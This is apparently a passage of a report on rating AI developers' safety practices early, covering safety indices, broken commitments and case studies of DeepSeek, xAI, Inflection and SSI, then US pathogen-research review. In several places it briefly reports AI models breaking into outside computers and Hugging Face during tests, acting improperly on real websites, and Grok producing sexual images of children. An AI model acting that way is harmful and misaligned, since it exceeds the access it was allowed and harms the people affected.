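| Safety framework | Managers deciding, once a model is ready, that its dangers are acceptable after all | The developer rewrites the framework |
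| Security measures | Theft of model weights, or a model reaching systems it should not | Nobody outside can check them |
| Whistleblower protection | Managers hiding a problem that staff have noticed | The company punishes staff in spite of its policy |
| Outside review | A developer missing or excusing its own mistakes | The reviewers arrive late or depend on the developer for money |

OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss the chief executive, and in November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman. Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) recounts that the staff rebelled, Altman returned, and several directors involved in his dismissal stepped down, including Ilya Sutskever, who later founded SSI. According to Tech Brew, Altman's allies have since filled the board. A reviewer who had read only the company's founding documents would have overestimated the board's power, because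 the staff could in effect overrule it.

Whistleblower policies can also differ from practice. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, reviewers thought Meta's policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement not to criticise it. The index also reports OpenAI's disclosure that external testers had finished their work only after a period of broad internal use, when some of the risk had already passed.

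### How ratings turn these features into scores

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its latest index, from July 2026, has 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts read files of evidence on each company, most of it public, and gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. They could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute converted the letters to numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 2.0 for a C. It then averaged the experts' grades in each domain and averaged the six domain scores.

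The last column of the table is a rough count of the indicators that could apply to a company on the day it opens.

| Domain | Indicators | Example | Best grade | Usable on day one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities | C+ | 0 |
| Current harms | 9 | Scores on safety tests | B− | 0 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Thresholds that trigger a response | B− | 4 |
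| Existential safety | 4 | A strategy for controlling very advanced AI | D+ | 1 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Quality of the whistleblower policy | B | 3 |
| Information sharing | 10 | Signing the European code of practice | B+ | 4 |

Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each received a C, and Meta (1.32) received a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored just under 0.9. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, with scores from 0.65 down to 0.33.

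Only 12 of the 37 indicators could apply to a brand-new developer, and it could satisfy all 12 by writing or signing something. Another 18 apply only once a developer has a model or a product. The remaining seven, which include published research, lobbying and the treatment of past whistleblowers, apply only once it has some history. The institute also chooses companies mainly by how capable their released models are, so SSI would not qualify, whatever its practices.

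Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can build in the safety controls they need. That is a fair objection to some of the tests on released models, but Mistral had also not published a safety framework, which an open developer can do as easily as a closed one.

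The institute admits that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. It does not grade spending on protecting model weights, because companies rarely publish enough about it. Protecting the weights may be the most important safeguard for a developer without a product.

#### Scoring the frameworks alone

SaferAI, a research nonprofit, rates only companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company's decisions. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one where it meets the highest standard. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than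 a statement that it "may".

For example, in an earlier set of SaferAI's scores, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) published, Anthropic scored 50% for covering known risks and 10% for explaining which risks it had left out. The two counted equally, so it got 30% for classifying known risks. That item made up 40% of the first group's score, and the group made up 25% of the total, so the item added 3 percentage points to Anthropic's overall score.

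In the later study, Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 51%. The scores are low partly because SaferAI took its standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop them. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had also helped write the third-placed framework, from the company G42.

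A smaller company can get a score this way if it has written a framework. Magic, whose policy METR also lists, scored 11%. But the score measures whether the framework contains the right promises, so a developer could score well with thresholds set far too high to catch anything.

The two ratings agree on first and second place, but this is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ratings, because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence when it grades frameworks. But SaferAI put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind by 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework contained firmer commitments, while the institute's broader index put Google DeepMind well ahead.

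Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced another safety index. It measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so it can't rate a developer that has no model.

### What companies did after promising

Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. It then looks for evidence that each company did what it promised, using material the companies themselves published before the end of 2024.

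The average score was 53%. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%, and Anthropic satisfied 80%. Apple satisfied four, though it had signed only about five months before the cutoff.

Average scores differed widely between promises. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that made no such models received full marks. Companies averaged only 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper elsewhere gives this second average as 22.9%, which cannot be right given the company scores it reports.

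A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of action, not that the company did nothing. Companies may have good security reasons not to disclose what they did, and some of the 11 hardly train models. The promises were also vague enough that two people scoring them separately agreed on only 76% of the judgments before discussing the rest. The study also cannot show how much the commitments changed companies' behavior, since some would have done the same things anyway.

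#### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to that amount and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. Tech Brew, citing the New Yorker, puts the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

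Even this promise was imprecise. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The promise also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total tripled over the next year, a fifth of the original amount would be less than 7% of the new total.

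On the most generous reading, 1% or 2% in the first year was on schedule. But OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, after about ten months, so the team could never receive the rest. A reviewer who had asked in July 2023 for a quarterly figure could have found the problem by the end of 2023, well before the team's leaders resigned.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions about the 20%. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, did reply to the wider criticism that Jan Leike, the team's co-leader, made when he left. They thanked him and wrote that OpenAI's safety work had to keep pace with the growing risks of its models. They also preferred testing models under development to theoretical work on future ones. That preference is defensible, but it does not explain why the team did not get the compute OpenAI had publicly promised it.

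#### Promises to pause

ARI, the advocacy group that wants mandatory disclosure of automated research, made a broader accusation in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (August 2026). It said each of the three leading developers had "walked back or worked around" its own safety commitments in the previous two years. ARI gave no examples and quoted no replies from the companies, so the claim alone is not much use to a reviewer.

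The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached a dangerous threshold. Anthropic's new policy, for example, commits it only to consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors do. The institute concluded that public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI differed enough from their companies' conduct to make commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Its index still gives companies credit for commitments because there is often little else to grade.

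Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicly endorsed the option of slowing down, provided that well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. They may be right that stopping alone would achieve little. But they already had competitors when they made their original promises, and a reviewer who relied on those promises would have wrongly predicted their later conduct.

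A developer may change its framework to correct mistakes rather than to weaken its commitments. Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders can't easily tell the difference unless the developer lists its changes and gives reasons. They describe the case of xAI, whose draft framework set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published in August, omitted them. xAI had also committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model.

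Some promises are easy to check, such as a promise to publish a safety framework. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published the frameworks they had promised, but six others, including Mistral and MiniMax, did not. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. This may make frameworks better evidence of later conduct than they used to be, but it may also lead developers to promise less.

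### Did better-rated developers have fewer incidents?

A fair test requires ratings made before the incidents. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave its highest grade, a C+, to Anthropic and OpenAI. The following month, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside computer, and later in 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The table lists several ratings alongside some of the incidents and complaints now public.

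| Developer | Institute's grade, December 2025 | Institute's score, July 2026 | SaferAI | White House promises | Incidents and complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 34% | 80% | Four break-ins during tests; improper actions on real websites |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.28 | 33% | 83% | Break-in at Hugging Face; a lawsuit over a user's suicide |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 20% | 77% (Google) | Lawsuits over deaths and self-harm linked to the chatbot company Character.AI |
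| Meta | D | 1.32 | 21% | 67% | Break-in during a test; a $375 million jury finding over children's safety |
| xAI | D | 0.65 | 16% | Did not sign | Reports that Grok produced sexual images of children on a large scale |

Counting only reported break-ins can make a good rating look like a warning sign, because the public hears only about incidents that a developer notices and discloses, or that somebody else exposes. Suppose a candid developer has 4 serious incidents in a year, and finds and publishes them all. A secretive one has 20, notices 10 and publishes 1. The candid developer will look worse to the public, although the secretive one had five times as many incidents.

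A developer that searches its records less thoroughly can make its public record look better, because it finds fewer incidents to report. Anthropic, for example, found its fourth break-in only by searching its records again.

Disclosure also affects the ratings. Ten of the institute's 37 indicators concern information sharing, and reviewers can give more credit when a company publishes more. A developer that becomes more open may therefore receive both a higher grade and a longer list of incidents, even if it runs its tests the same way as before.

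The leading developers also have more opportunities for incidents, because they run more tests, with models that are better at breaking into systems. A raw count of incidents is therefore nearly useless for comparing developers. Anthropic found its four break-ins among roughly 481 million transcripts, or fewer than one per 100 million. A reviewer could compare that rate with another developer's if both had searched equally thoroughly and run similar tests.

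Evidence of harm from released products depends a little less on disclosure by the developer, because users, journalists and lawyers can expose the harm. The reports about Grok seem to support xAI's failing grade, but reviewers had already seen them when they chose the grade, so they can't count as a successful prediction by the July 2026 index. Courts may also reject allegations in the lawsuits against the better-rated companies.

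The incidents are also hard to rank by severity, because an unauthorised login, a stolen file and a death are different kinds of harm. Companies with more users will face more complaints even if each user is equally safe. So few companies are rated that one serious incident at Google DeepMind or Mistral could reverse any apparent pattern in the table.

### Safety climate and corporate ratings

Other industries have enough workplaces and accidents for a better test. Researchers there usually use questionnaires to measure safety climate, which is employees' shared sense of how seriously their managers take safety. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of many earlier studies. The correlation between safety climate and accidents was roughly −0.4 when researchers used a work group's shared view, but only about −0.1 when they used each person's own view.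 The group's view therefore accounted for about 16% of the variation in accidents, and the individual's for 1% or 2%.

Some of the link between safety climate and injuries runs from injuries to climate. In *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), Beus, Payne and colleagues found that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than the climate predicted injuries. People who have recently seen a colleague hurt will probably give their managers lower marks for safety. Safety climate also predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to judge an AI developer years in advance.

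Before a developer has a model, a regulator could survey its staff anonymously about whether anyone has delayed an experiment for safety reasons and what happened to that person afterwards. Managers would find it harder to control the answers than the wording of a safety framework, although employees who own shares have a financial reason to make the company look good. In a company of 20 people, staff may also doubt that their answers are anonymous.

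Ratings of corporate responsibility are a closer match for AI safety ratings, and their record is poor. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2009) tested the environmental ratings of KLD, a research firm that listed each company's "strengths", such as good management systems, separately from "concerns", such as past trouble with regulators. Companies with more concerns went on to have slightly more pollution and legal violations, but the strengths did not predict either outcome.

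In *Do ESG Funds Make Stakeholder-Friendly Investments?* (2022), Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that companies' scores for environmental, social and governance performance were correlated with how much they voluntarily disclosed, but not with how well they had obeyed labour and environmental laws. Rating agencies also do not agree closely with one another. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon reported an average correlation of 0.54 between the scores of six agencies.

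A safety framework may restrain an AI developer more than an environmental policy restrains a factory. But a new developer's file would consist almost entirely of what KLD called strengths, because the company is too young to have accumulated concerns. The reviewer could create a short track record by asking for commitments that come due within months. For example, a developer might commit to giving its safety team a stated number of chips this quarter and let the cloud provider confirm that the team received them.

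## Four developers judged on what was visible early

DeepSeek, xAI and Inflection AI were new in 2022 or 2023, and outsiders can now compare what was known about them then with what they did later. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has not released anything yet, so any judgment of it is a forecast.

The judgments below use only what was public on a fixed date.

| Developer | Date of judgment | Main evidence on that date |
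|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 23 May 2023 | Its founder's first public interview |
| Inflection AI | 29 June 2023 | Its funding announcement and the press coverage of it |
| xAI | 12 July 2023 | Its launch, and a press report that spring about its chips |
| SSI | 27 July 2026 | Its joint announcement with Nvidia, and reports of earlier funding |

These four cases can illustrate early judgment, but they can't measure its accuracy. All four companies are famous, and anyone choosing them today already knows how three turned out. A cutoff date excludes later facts, but hindsight can still influence which early facts seem important. A fair test would also include the start-ups that bought thousands of chips in 2023 and that few people have heard of since.

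### DeepSeek

High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI in its trading, announced in April 2023 that it would build large AI models. In May it named the new company DeepSeek, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave an interview that appears in English as *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023).

The interview was most informative about compute. High-Flyer had spent about 200 million yuan on a first machine with 1,100 chips, then about 1 billion yuan (roughly $150 million) in 2021 on a second with about 10,000 Nvidia A100s. No more than five companies in China reportedly had over 10,000 such chips. An A100 is about a third as fast as the chips in the earlier example, so a 90-day run on the second machine at 40% of full speed would use about 10^25 FLOP.

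Liang's aim was artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities. He planned to start with language models, build no applications and share most of the results publicly. He said you could tell believers in AI from speculators because believers buy chips in bulk or sign long contracts with a cloud provider. These purchases and contracts are another example of a costly signal. But he also mentioned that High-Flyer had resold old chips for a lot of money, and a company that can resell its chips risks less by buying them than the price suggests.

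DeepSeek's other inputs were less promising. Venture capitalists wanted a quick return, so High-Flyer itself was paying for the research. DeepSeek's core technical staff were mainly new graduates and people one or two years out of university. A reviewer who looked for experienced recruits would have rated the company lower.

There was little evidence about practice. Liang did not mention safety, and he thought innovation needed as little management as possible. His company had no written statement of its culture because he believed written rules got in the way. A reviewer could reasonably have treated this as a mild warning, since safety procedures usually have to be written down.

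On this evidence, the reviewer should have expected DeepSeek to train a large model within a year or two, but might have doubted that the model would be very good.

In May 2024, DeepSeek released V2, a very good model that cost about one-seventieth as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and set off a price war among Chinese developers. Its new design let one part of the model run on 5% to 13% of the usual memory. Liang credited the idea to a young researcher, and nobody on the V2 team had returned to China from abroad. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, which translates a second interview with Liang, reports that the later R1 model beat OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests.

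Liang himself might not have predicted this from his chips alone. In the second interview, in July 2024, he estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the world's leaders to get the same result.

People who knew him had judged him less accurately than they could have by simply counting his chips. Fortune (2025) quotes a business partner who remembered a "very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" talking about building a cluster of 10,000 chips. "We didn't take him seriously," the partner said. The partner had assumed that only giants such as ByteDance and Alibaba could do it.

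The number of chips DeepSeek went on to use is still disputed. The company has said that it trained V2 and V3 on H800s and H20s, less powerful chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Baptista reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, claimed without offering evidence that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. ChinaTalk repeats the analyst Dylan Patel's best guess, which was also more than 50,000 chips of that generation. Either they were right and DeepSeek soon had far more chips than the 2023 count, or it used its chips unusually well. In both cases, 10,000 chips were a good reason to pay attention to a company with no products and no famous staff.

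DeepSeek kept its promise to share its models. Outsiders can examine an open model, but the developer can't recall it if somebody finds a dangerous use. The Future of Life Institute gave the company a failing grade for safety in July 2026. That fits the mild warning in the interview, though the grade partly reflects how little DeepSeek discloses.

Liang's funding plans were less stable. In July 2024 he said that he had no short-term plans to raise money and that money had never been the problem. According to a transcript published by The Low Down, he later held a fundraising meeting, where somebody asked how long China's shortage of compute would hold it back.

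### xAI

Elon Musk launched xAI on 12 July 2023 to "understand the true nature of the universe". McBride (2023) reported that the company's website described a team from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Tesla and other leading companies in the field. Gizmodo counted 11 people besides Musk and noted that their earlier projects included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In April, unnamed sources had told Business Insider that Musk had bought about 10,000 AI chips.

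xAI had about as much computing power as High-Flyer if those chips were A100s, and about three times as much if they were H100s. Its staff were far more experienced than DeepSeek's, and Musk could pay for more chips without venture capital. The stated aim added almost nothing to the risk assessment, because a company could pursue it with or without building a language model.

The signs about the company's practices were unusually good for a company one day old. Its adviser was Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Musk had been warning about AI for years, and *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’* (Pastis, 2023) described those warnings alongside the launch.

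However, the press reported Musk's chip purchase within weeks of his signing a March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. A careful reviewer would have given the purchase more weight than the signature because it cost far more. Even so, most reviewers would probably have expected xAI to be more careful than DeepSeek.

The forecast of capability was right. xAI says that in 2024 it built the first part of its Colossus 1 data center in 122 days. The site now has at least 30 times the computing power of the chips Musk had reportedly bought by April 2023. By July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 was good enough at cyberattacks to exceed the thresholds in the company's draft safety framework.

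xAI has not clearly taken the lead, though. Hiscott and colleagues list a new model from SpaceXAI, xAI's successor, among the releases of mid-2026, but describe OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies "racing intensely". Hendrycks, the adviser from 2023, is a co-author. Anthropic, a competitor, now uses the data center that xAI built so quickly.

The reassuring signs about xAI's practices were misleading. xAI dropped those thresholds and later received a failing safety grade amid reports that Grok had produced sexual images of children.

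An adviser can recommend caution but usually can't stop a release, and a founder who fears AI may conclude that he should build it first. xAI might have done worse without Hendrycks. It published a safety framework, which some other developers never did, but outsiders can't tell how much he contributed to it.

### Inflection AI

Two weeks before xAI's launch, a reviewer would have found stronger signs of capability at Inflection AI, another start-up. Inflection already had a chatbot, Pi, and a model, Inflection-1, which it considered about as good as GPT-3.5. Because it had a product, the useful forecast was about what it would do next.

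On 29 June 2023, Inflection AI (2023) announced that it had raised $1.3 billion, bringing its total funding to $1.525 billion. Its backers included Microsoft, Nvidia and Bill Gates. The Decoder's *Inflection raises $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia, and others for generative AI* (2023) put the company's value at $4 billion.

Most of the money was for a cluster of 22,000 H100s, which Inflection called the largest AI cluster in the world. Its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, said the cluster had about three times the computing power OpenAI had used to train its then-current model, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft-Backed Chatbot Maker Inflection AI Raises $1.3bn*. Inflection gave the cluster's full speed as 22 × 10^18 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, a 90-day run would use about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, seven times as much as the same run on High-Flyer's chips.

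The team was strong too. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, and his colleagues came from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta. Every input that helps predict capability suggested that Inflection would soon have one of the world's best models.

Inflection's stated aim was much gentler, to make a "kind and supportive companion" for everyone. It was also a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit. A reviewer might have worried about lonely users becoming dependent on Pi, but had little reason to expect Pi to help with weapons. About three weeks later, Inflection signed the voluntary commitments to the White House. That was too late to count here, but it would have slightly reassured a reviewer who had waited a month.

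The forecast still looked right in early March 2024, when Inflection announced a model that it described as close to GPT-4. Later that month, less than nine months after the funding announcement, Microsoft hired Suleyman, his co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of the staff. The remaining company turned to making AI for other businesses.

Inflection had passed Liang's test for believers by committing most of a very large sum to chips. This was good evidence that the company meant to train large models, but couldn't show that it would still want to a year later.

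If a regulator had flagged Inflection in June 2023 as a likely source of dangerous capabilities, that would probably have been a false alarm about the company, which stopped competing before it had built anything publicly known to be dangerous. But the people who knew how to train its models took that knowledge to Microsoft, which had more money and more chips. A regulator that followed the team would have to keep the case open.

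It might also have lost track of the team. Fortune (2024) asked what the deal was if it wasn't an acquisition, when the US Federal Trade Commission was already examining Microsoft's $13 billion partnership with OpenAI. A regulator that looks only at mergers could miss most of a developer's staff moving to another company.

If the regulator had imposed strict conditions on Inflection in July 2023, people might now credit or blame those conditions for the company's exit from the race, although as far as anyone knows it would have left anyway.

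### Safe Superintelligence

A judgment of SSI on 27 July 2026 has one advantage over the other three, which is that nobody yet knows the answer.

SSI raised $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in September 2024, three months after its founding, and $2 billion more at a $32 billion valuation in April 2025. FutureSearch also lists a reported attempt by Meta to buy the company in June 2025, which SSI rejected. Daniel Gross, one of SSI's three founders, left that month, according to 智东西.

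In their July 2026 announcement, NVIDIA and SSI stated that their partnership would let SSI increase its compute "by an order of magnitude". *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that SSI expects this to take 12 months.

The companies did not publish a starting figure, so outsiders can't tell how much computing power a tenfold increase would give SSI. If SSI had the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, it would soon have 10,000, enough for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at a quarter of full speed. If it had 20,000, it would soon have 200,000, enough for about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The higher starting figure is plausible, because renting 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each costs about $350 million a year and SSI had raised $3 billion by April 2025.

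Compute may also be a poorer guide to SSI than to its competitors. In a November 2025 interview, Ilya Sutskever, its chief executive, called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said he expected an age of research to follow. SSI may need less compute than others for the same result if it has found a better method, but the new chips may not help much if it hasn't. Sutskever said in the announcement, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up", which suggests he thinks the small experiments have worked, though he was raising money at the time.

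A reviewer that day could reasonably have forecast that SSI would be able to train a strong model within about two years, given its staff and the chips it expected. The reviewer would have had much less reason to expect SSI to show the model to anyone. At its founding, SSI had promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and to protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. But it had published no safety framework outsiders could use to check the first promise.

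SSI may already be finding the second promise hard to keep. A month after the Nvidia announcement, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. One investor, Gavin Baker of Atreides, reportedly said that SSI would launch its first model by early the following week.

SSI had still released nothing by mid-November, according to FutureSearch (2026). Baker was an insider and gave a precise date, but a reviewer who relied on him would have been wrong within days. SSI may have delayed the launch, or the report may have been mistaken.

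Globes also reported speculation that SSI's model can update its own weights as it reads, and so keep learning after training. If the rumour is true, it matters a great deal for safety, because developers now test a model before release on the assumption that its weights will stay the same. A model whose weights kept changing could pass every test in March and behave differently in June.

In its longer forecast, FutureSearch gave a 42% chance that SSI will make nothing public through 2028. Outsiders may therefore have to judge SSI by its inputs for several more years, during which it could train and use powerful models internally.

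### Which inputs pointed the right way

In the summer of 2023, a list of companies with at least 10,000 AI chips would have included DeepSeek, Inflection and, if the press reports were right, xAI. A list of start-ups that had announced $1 billion or more from outside investors would have included Inflection but not the other two. Chips were the better guide in these cases, and the chip list would have included a hedge fund that people in the industry had dismissed. But Inflection, the one that dropped out, would have ranked first of the three by chips. The chip list would also have included other companies, and nobody can work out its precision without knowing what became of them all.

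Early signs were a less reliable guide to developers' practices than to their capabilities. A reviewer who relied on the signs about practice would have trusted xAI more than DeepSeek, and both later received failing grades. The most useful sign may have been Liang's plan to share his models, because DeepSeek did go on to share them.

In the table, "right" means the input pointed towards what happened later. Several entries are debatable, especially for Inflection, where the entry depends on whether the reviewer was judging the company or its staff.

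| Question and input | DeepSeek | xAI | Inflection AI | SSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability:** compute and money | Chips right, lack of outside funding wrong | Right | Right about its next models, wrong about the company's future | Open |
| **Capability:** staff | Wrong | Right | Right about its next models, wrong about the company's future | Open |
| **Capability:** stated aims | Right | Too vague to help | Little help | Open |
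| **Capability:** safety governance | No help | No help | No help | No help |
| **Practice:** compute and money | No help | No help | No help | No help |
| **Practice:** staff | Little help | Little help | Little help | Open |
| **Practice:** stated aims | Right about open release | Wrong, because the founder's warnings were reassuring | Too short a record | Open |
| **Practice:** safety governance | Weak warning, probably right | Wrong, because the safety adviser was reassuring | Too short a record | Almost nothing to judge |

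## Review of gain-of-function research before it is funded

For more than a decade, the US government has decided which pathogen experiments are too dangerous to fund, basing some of those decisions on the scientists' plans alone. The record of these decisions is short and mostly secret, but it is one of the few records of research being reviewed before it has results.

Gain-of-function research covers any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger trait. The contested experiments make pathogens more transmissible or more harmful. In two studies published in 2012, researchers altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble ours. *High Risk Research* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, sets out the arguments about such work. Supporters value the ferret studies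 for identifying mutations that might let bird flu spread between people, which health officials can watch for in nature. Critics worry that an altered virus could escape or be stolen, or that somebody could use the published method to make a weapon.

GAO interviewed eight experts. Seven thought the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, and seven thought it could be risky. They split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. One critic pointed out that a dangerous mutation found in a laboratory may never occur in nature, in which case a vaccine against it would be useless. If the supporters are right, refusing a safe experiment could also lead to deaths.

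### The pause and the 2017 framework

Flu researchers voluntarily paused their gain-of-function experiments for a year in 2012, according to Scientific American. Debate over the experiments resumed in the summer of 2014 after accidents in federal laboratories. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, believing they had killed them, and other government researchers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a cold room. Neither accident involved gain-of-function work, but both made it harder to assume that laboratories would keep dangerous organisms contained.

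That October, the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, identified 21 affected projects, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). In 2016 the government's biosecurity advisory board, NSABB, concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra review. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, set up that review in 2017.

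The 2017 framework applied to enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, or ePPPs. A potential pandemic pathogen is one that would probably spread widely and uncontrollably among people and probably cause serious illness or death. It counts as enhanced if someone has made it more transmissible or more virulent. The framework excluded viruses found in nature, however dangerous, and the work of collecting and sequencing them. It also excluded some routine steps in making vaccines.

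A proposal went through five steps:

1. A scientist applied for money, and expert reviewers judged the scientific merit of the proposal.
2. If the agency was considering funding it, staff decided whether the work was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an ePPP. At the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most of this research, a programme officer picked out possible cases and a committee decided which to refer.
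3. The agency sent those cases to a review group in the department, with an analysis of risks and benefits and a plan for reducing the risks.
4. The group judged each case against eight criteria.
5. The group made a recommendation. The agency could accept or ignore it, and then had to report its decision to the group and to the White House science office.

Under the criteria, the science had to be sound, the pathogen had to be a credible source of a future pandemic, and the benefits had to justify the risks. Research did not qualify if a safer method would answer the question equally well. The laboratory had to show that it could work safely and respond quickly to an accident, which the group judged partly from the laboratory's past record. The other criteria concerned ethics, responsible publication and whether the type of funding allowed continuing oversight.

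These are sensible questions, but the group could ask them only about projects that a funding agency had referred to it, so the agency that wanted to fund an experiment also decided whether the group would see it.

### Four projects

The group reviewed four projects while the framework was in effect. The table is based on *Research Reviews*, published by the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of HHS that coordinated the reviews.

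| Project | Referred | The group's judgment | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| How H7N9 bird flu could become airborne | 2018 | Acceptable with changes | NIAID released the money in 2019, and its support has since ended |
| How bird flu viruses spread between mammals | 2018 | Acceptable with changes | NIAID released the money in 2019, and its support ended in August 2020 |
| A network of influenza research centres | 2019 | ePPP parts not acceptable as proposed | NIH funded the other parts until March 2021 |
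| Not public | 2024 | ePPP parts not acceptable as proposed | NIAID funded none of the project |

NIH had already funded the first two projects the group reviewed. It awarded both grants in 2013, and the researchers used the money for other work during the pause. The group found no safer way to answer the same questions but recommended changes to raise the benefits and lower the risks. GAO found that the new terms of both grants matched the recommendations, including extra reporting.

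GAO and ASPR disagree about the third project. In January 2023, GAO reported that the group had found it acceptable with extra safeguards, and that NIH had funded it after the researchers switched to methods that didn't involve an ePPP. ASPR says the group rejected the ePPP parts as proposed. ASPR is probably right, since it coordinated the group. The difference is large because there were only four cases, and the group refused something in two of them by ASPR's account but only one by GAO's.

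HHS does not publish proposals it has declined to fund, so outsiders can't examine either refusal.

Four referrals is also very few compared with the amount of research on dangerous organisms. Officials told GAO that from December 2017 to June 2024, NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 projects a year involving agents and toxins listed as especially dangerous. Most of those projects may have had nothing to do with making a pathogen spread more easily. Still, an outsider can't tell whether the group received so few referrals because few experiments met the definition or because NIH staff read it narrowly.

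### "Reasonably anticipated"

In 2023, GAO mainly criticized HHS for never explaining how likely a dangerous result had to be before a project was "reasonably anticipated" to produce one. An expert told the auditors that some people might take the phrase to mean more likely than not, and others certain.

Suppose scientists estimate a 20% chance that an experiment will produce an ePPP. An official who reads the phrase as "more likely than not" would not refer the project to the group, while one who reads it as "a realistic possibility" would. Both would be following the framework. If 50 such experiments went ahead, about 10 would produce an ePPP, and under the first reading the group would have seen none of them.

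HHS and CDC officials accepted that a clearer test would help. NIH officials thought the existing one was adequate, although NIAID had written its own guidance telling staff to err on the side of inclusion. GAO recommended that HHS write a standard. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and had not written one by December 2025.

NSABB (2023) also concluded that the 2017 framework could overlook some relevant research. It recommended that reviewers ask whether an activity could produce an ePPP, whatever the experimental method, and that scientists and their institutions help find such projects, a job the framework had given to the funding agency.

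Officials have sometimes learned of risky work only because somebody volunteered to tell them. In April 2021, an institution told the CDC about planned research that could enhance SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. Later that year, under a separate programme, the CDC added certain hybrids of that virus and the original SARS virus to its list of controlled agents. But the rule did not cover a hybrid of two SARS-CoV-2 strains that researchers at Boston University described in October 2022.

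### The EcoHealth grant

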